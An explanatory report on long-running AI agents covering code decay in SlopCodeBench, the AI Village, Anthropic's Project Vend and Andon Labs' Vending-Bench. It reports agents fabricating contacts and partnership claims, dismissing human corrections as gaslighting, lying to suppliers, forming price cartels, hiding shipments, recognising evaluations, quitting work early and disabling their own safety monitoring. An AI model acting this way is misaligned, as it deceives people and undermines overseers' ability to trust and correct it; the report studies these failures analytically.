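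Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Opus 4.5 had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. The plateau therefore seems to depend on the model as much as on the loop, though Carlini did not test whether planners or stacked reviewers would have helped the agents get past it.

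### Extending the same code again and again

A compiler for an existing language and a copy of SQLite both have complete descriptions from the start. In ordinary software work, new requests arrive after the program exists, and early design choices can make them easy or hard to meet. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent sees only the newest requirements and has to extend its own earlier code.

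In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to extend the tool to support two more languages, search by code structure, make automatic corrections and support another three languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later. The tests are hidden, and the requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the program's structure itself.

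The researchers measured two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* describes how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Every function gets a weight,

complexity × √(number of lines)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, roughly one more than its number of branches. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

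Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. Each small function weighs 4 × 5 = 20 and the large one 20 × 10 = 200, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If the agent adds ten branches and 44 lines to the large function, its weight rises to 30 × 12 = 360 and erosion to 64%. If the agent instead splits the same code equally between two new functions, erosion falls to 44%.

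Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and no agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This measure is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so an agent that leaves an early mistake uncorrected fails every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% when only the tests of each checkpoint's main features were counted.

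Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because it handled seven options with nearly identical code instead of one shared function.

The code decayed even though every checkpoint began with a new conversation. Restarts leave the earlier code in place, so they cannot prevent this kind of decay unless the new agent also repairs the code.

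### How serious is the decay?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 past versions of each.

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as it typically did per sampled change in the open-source projects. These rates are not directly comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while a human developer's change may fix a single line. The difference in verbosity may be somewhat inflated, because verbosity, unlike erosion, was measured using 137 patterns, some of which the researchers based on wasteful code they had seen agents write.

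Whether erosion does harm is less certain. In an appendix, the researchers report that it had almost no correlation with the agent's success at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The program's length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The longest problem has eight checkpoints, and erosion may become serious only after many more extensions. It may also matter more to people, who have to read the code.

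The share of checkpoints at which the main features worked fell from 64.6% at the start of the problems to 35.5% at the end. However, later requirements may have been harder, and an agent that crashed scored zero on everything that remained. Researchers could find out how much of the drop comes from poor code by replacing the agent's program with a well-structured one halfway through and comparing the results.

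The agents wrote better code when the researchers listed bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, lower than in the open-source projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. In most cases quality still got worse over the course of a problem, although GPT-5.4's improved. The tidier code was also not more correct, at least in the short run. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%.

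These results do not contradict Cursor's. Cursor's agents had the whole SQLite manual from the start, and its new harness had reviewers and a way to split large files, which the agents in SlopCodeBench lacked. Running Cursor's harness on SlopCodeBench would show whether these remedies still work when the requirements keep changing.

### Critics with products to sell

Dex Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, argues that newer models still have this problem. He ran several models on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 checkpoints in total, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (September 2026). Fable and Sol each passed every test at 10 checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 did so at 8 and 7. All the models accumulated defects as the problems went on. Horthy acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. His figures also cannot show how much models have improved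 since the original study, because he used only some of its problems.

He also describes a failure at his own company, HumanLayer. For three or four months, the company let agents build software with little supervision and left questionable code in place to see whether they would recover, but they did not. The program grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four processes exchanging messages in several ways, and the company abandoned it.

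Cursor's agents, by contrast, recovered from a badly broken codebase within a few days after a major reorganisation. A likely reason for the difference is that code that does not compile produces error messages, while a needlessly complicated design can pass every test. This would also explain why errors in Cursor's browser stayed rare even though its code was hard to maintain.

Horthy proposes two causes of decay. The first is that agents imitate the code they find, so one poor decision becomes an example for the next. Experiments in which agents copied cheats and other habits from earlier work make this plausible. He also blames training, arguing that models earn rewards when tests pass and face "no penalty for eroding codebase maintainability" (quoted in PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*). If he is right about training, a better harness can only partly solve the problem.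 But instructions alone cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, so the models can write cleaner code than they do by default.

Like Cursor, Horthy has a commercial interest. HumanLayer sold tools that help people supervise coding agents. AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy* records that Factory, a coding-agent company, announced its purchase of HumanLayer in November 2026. Horthy now works at Factory.

Another critic, Jason Gorman, sells training for software developers. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that people who report long successful runs have often missed the failures. Carlini similarly warns that when nobody watches the agents, it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done. This argument is more convincing than Gorman's claim that the browser and the C compiler "didn't work". That claim goes too far, since the browser displayed real pages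 and the compiler built Linux.

### A person at every merge

Agents can also run unattended for months while a person decides what to keep. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small computer that starts a coding agent five times a day to work on eight of his software projects. The main agent looks for failed checks, comments from Holloran and open requests, then gives each task to a worker. It can also create some of its own tasks by turning ideas from earlier work into new requests.

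A worker must run the project's tests and send its changes to a separate reviewing agent, which cannot see the worker's reasoning. The worker fixes whatever the reviewer finds and resubmits until the reviewer has no more objections. Automatic checks then run, and Holloran sees the change only if they pass. The agents' account has no permission to approve or merge anything.

In one run in November, the agents proposed 36 changes, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. Most of the changes may have been good, or he may have had little time to examine each one. He publishes no measure of code quality and has no comparison with a run that did not require his approval, so his account cannot show how much drift he prevented. The agents also wrote 98 notes about past problems, and some of these correct earlier notes, which shows that notes can be wrong.

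Cursor's system could not work this way because, at its peak, the new harness saved about 1,000 changes per second, far more than anyone could read. The rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used a compromise. According to The Decoder, 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Bun's developer says he spent most of those days reading the agents' output for problems and having Claude change the loop when he found any. He tested the finished code partly with about a million automatic checks that worked whatever language the program was written in, so he could compare the agents' version with the original's behaviour.

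## Observations of agents running without a fixed score

The coding groups had compilers and test suites that caught at least some of their mistakes. Agents with a broad aim, such as raising money for charity or running a shop, get much less feedback. They can see a bank balance or subscriber count, but these figures change slowly and for many reasons, so an agent can rarely tell whether an afternoon's work helped. Most of the evidence on such agents comes from people who ran them and watched what they did.

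### The AI Village

In April 2025 the research initiative AI Digest started the AI Village, in which models from several companies pursue shared goals in public. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a memory file. The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks, and the agents divide the work among themselves in a single group chat. The Village began with four agents running for two hours each weekday. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), an outside observer's account, describes 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

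Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the project's first nine months for its organisers. Nineteen models worked on 16 goals, each lasting 20 to 80 hours. At first people could join the chat, and with their help the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. The agents also made $200 from merchandise, partly after the organisers closed the chat to outsiders. Later they gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week and recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed without a control condition.

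The agents probably gained little from working as a group. In a few trials, the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, and it typically did about as well as the whole Village. Kim and colleagues also found almost no benefit from teams on average. Sharing information did help in a contest to play the most video games. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and, in Tekofsky's judgement, scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared chat, agents stayed with the game they had started. A message from another agent can apparently help a stuck agent change course, much as fresh starts did in Cai and colleagues' research loops.

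### A contact list that did not exist

While the agents were organising the event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts. No such list existed, but the other agents agreed that it did, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. According to Tekofsky, o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated them as real. Every agent read the same chat, so one false claim could reach all of them at once.

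Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode. Agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when people told them so, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their own search as evidence that the document was real. In a later history of the Village, one of the agents wrote that they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Corrections from people therefore don't always settle a question, because agents still have to interpret them and decide what to write down.

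The Village's memory system makes this harder. After every 40 actions, an agent adds what it considers important to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. The file tends to keep conclusions and lose the doubts and reasons behind them. A note such as "That issue has been resolved" leaves out the evidence the next session would need to check it.

The clearest case of error accumulation came from agents given the goal of reducing global poverty. They built a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded this reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful and made a note to mention it in all future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100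 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

The theory of repeated rewriting predicts that notes drift towards what the model would have written anyway, and the final claim reads like an ordinary sales testimonial. But the agents were also trying to persuade people, which could have changed the claim in the same way even if they had forgotten nothing. The organisers later discovered that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails for this goal and for a game they had made. Most of the emails contained invented claims about partnerships or users, though only a few dozen reached a real address. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

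### Preparation in place of the goal

Agents can also drift without believing anything false. Kozobarich reports that agents turned a scavenger hunt into something like a global logistics platform. Each addition, such as a dashboard or a backup procedure, addressed a problem that could conceivably arise, but together they obscured the hunt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the agents, wrote that agents "drift toward locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

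Kozobarich also retells an anecdote from the political scientist Andy Hall, who had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. They warned one another about getting bogged down but kept adding to it. Like the story of Park and Choi's anonymous web service, this anecdote cannot show how common the pattern is.

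Other agents did too little. During a series of short, broken sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents. Tekofsky writes that even the better agents of late 2025 often became less effective after doing the most obvious tasks. Without a score, this plateau can be hard to recognise because the agent may look either busy or finished.

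### Newer models in the same Village

Models from late 2025 did better than those from the spring. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, which GPT-5.2 had not done by the time of Tekofsky's review. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for two weeks as if it were trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong places, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches in a tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed eight matches and made eight exhibits.

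Those counts measure pace, not quality. The comparison is also less reliable because the organisers changed their guidance over the year and ran only one copy of each model, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled its memory with reports of interface errors, which led it to expect more of them. A new copy without those reports might never have concluded that it was trapped.

Stronger models did not always get better results either. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, a May 2026 post on the AI Village blog, Kozobarich describes a 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. The post's subtitle, "It helps if your donors are human", suggests one explanation for the result. The agents also put more effort into proving that the campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors, and they had rules against contacting strangers. These rules prevent more invented partnerships, but they make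 it harder to find donors.

### A shop with an AI manager

Unlike the Village, where agents worked as equals, the shop described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had one agent managing another. In the first phase, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, a single agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Customers could talk to it on the workplace messaging service Slack. Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted into the context window. Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

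For the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. They also added two agents: Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the "CEO", which set targets for Claudius and ruled on its financial requests. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

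The manager, Seymour Cash, in effect screened requests to treat customers leniently, but not strictly. After it arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. The manager refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

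The two agents also drifted off topic when they talked to each other. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night and moved from business to messages about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated sales of $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Each agent answered the other's praise with more praise, and nobody else was there to redirect them. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions.

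People had to step in on more serious matters too. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected CEO, and the project's supervisors had to reinstate Seymour Cash. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person was involved in every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

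According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius must look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Clothius also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. The shop clearly improved, but Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staff during the same period, and customers grew tired of asking for discounts, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

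### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a repeatable simulation of the shop. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the agent cannot pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Because the agent works alone, the benchmark tests whether it can stay on course for a long time but doesn't test whether delegation helps.

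GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in September 2026, at $15,515. The table compares three other models from that month with their predecessors, using figures from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model family | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | GPT-5.6: $9,619 | GPT-6: $14,428 |
| Grok | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |

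Newer models have generally earned more, and the best score has risen by about $822 a month. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may be chance, because it is smaller than Andon Labs' margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse, so agents can run for a long time without drifting, at least when they have a single clear goal and good tools for notes and reminders. Models still have much room to improve. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

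The balance does not show how an agent earned its money. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its old distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, where it could shape later decisions. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

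These lies reflect a gap between the measured score and the true score, rather than goal drift in the strict sense. The agent's instructions make its year-end bank balance the only measure of success, but a real owner would presumably not want a business that cheats its suppliers. The behaviour also differs between versions. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other agents, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

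Recent models may also recognise the test. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, described a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. By late 2025, the Village's agents also assumed more often that they were being trained or evaluated.

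### Fifteen businesses with twelve sales

*Vending-Bench 2* simulates the customers, but in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Fifteen of these businesses made 12 sales between them and lost a total of $2,742. Ten sold nothing, and none made a profit. These results suggest that finding something strangers want to buy is much harder than running a simulated vending machine. They don't show that the agents would never succeed, since many new businesses lose money at first.

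Andon Labs' vending machines had an easier start because they stood in offices full of people interested in AI. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven machines by that month, and sales had passed $14,000. When an agent asked, company staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee.

### How often, and why

Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". An observation like the contact list proves that a whole group of agents can come to accept a false claim, and the chat logs show how it happened, but they don't show how often to expect it. If a failure occurred in exactly one of the 16 goals, and the goals were independent, the true failure rate per goal could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%.

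False statements may be common among the agents even if deliberate invention is rare. The organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in every 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. This count would leave out o3's placeholder data if o3 never stated an intention to invent them. It would also leave out an exaggerated claim that an agent had come to believe from its own notes. Counting more cases this way would therefore not show how common false statements are.

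Memorable failures also get more attention than dull ones. For example, agents might fail 310 times, 10 times in a bizarre way and 300 times by quietly doing nothing useful. If observers write about 8 of the bizarre failures and 3 of the dull ones, 73% of the reported failures will be bizarre, although the real share is 3%. Agents talking all night about transcendence make a better story than an agent that stops looking for donors once it has done the obvious tasks, but the second problem may do more harm.

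Results also depend on who deals with the agents. In another test of the shop, reported by Futurism, agents with a starting balance of $1,000 ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Anthropic had invited the journalists to look for weaknesses, and they found creative ways to get things for free. The test is strong evidence that determined people could exploit these agents, but weak evidence of how the agents would handle ordinary customers.

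Incident reports from companies have similar limits, and companies also choose which incidents to publish. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. Sub-agents were involved, according to the news digest Agent Community. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company would have to run the same tasks many times with and without sub-agents to find out whether delegation contributed, and publish the number of runs and failures.
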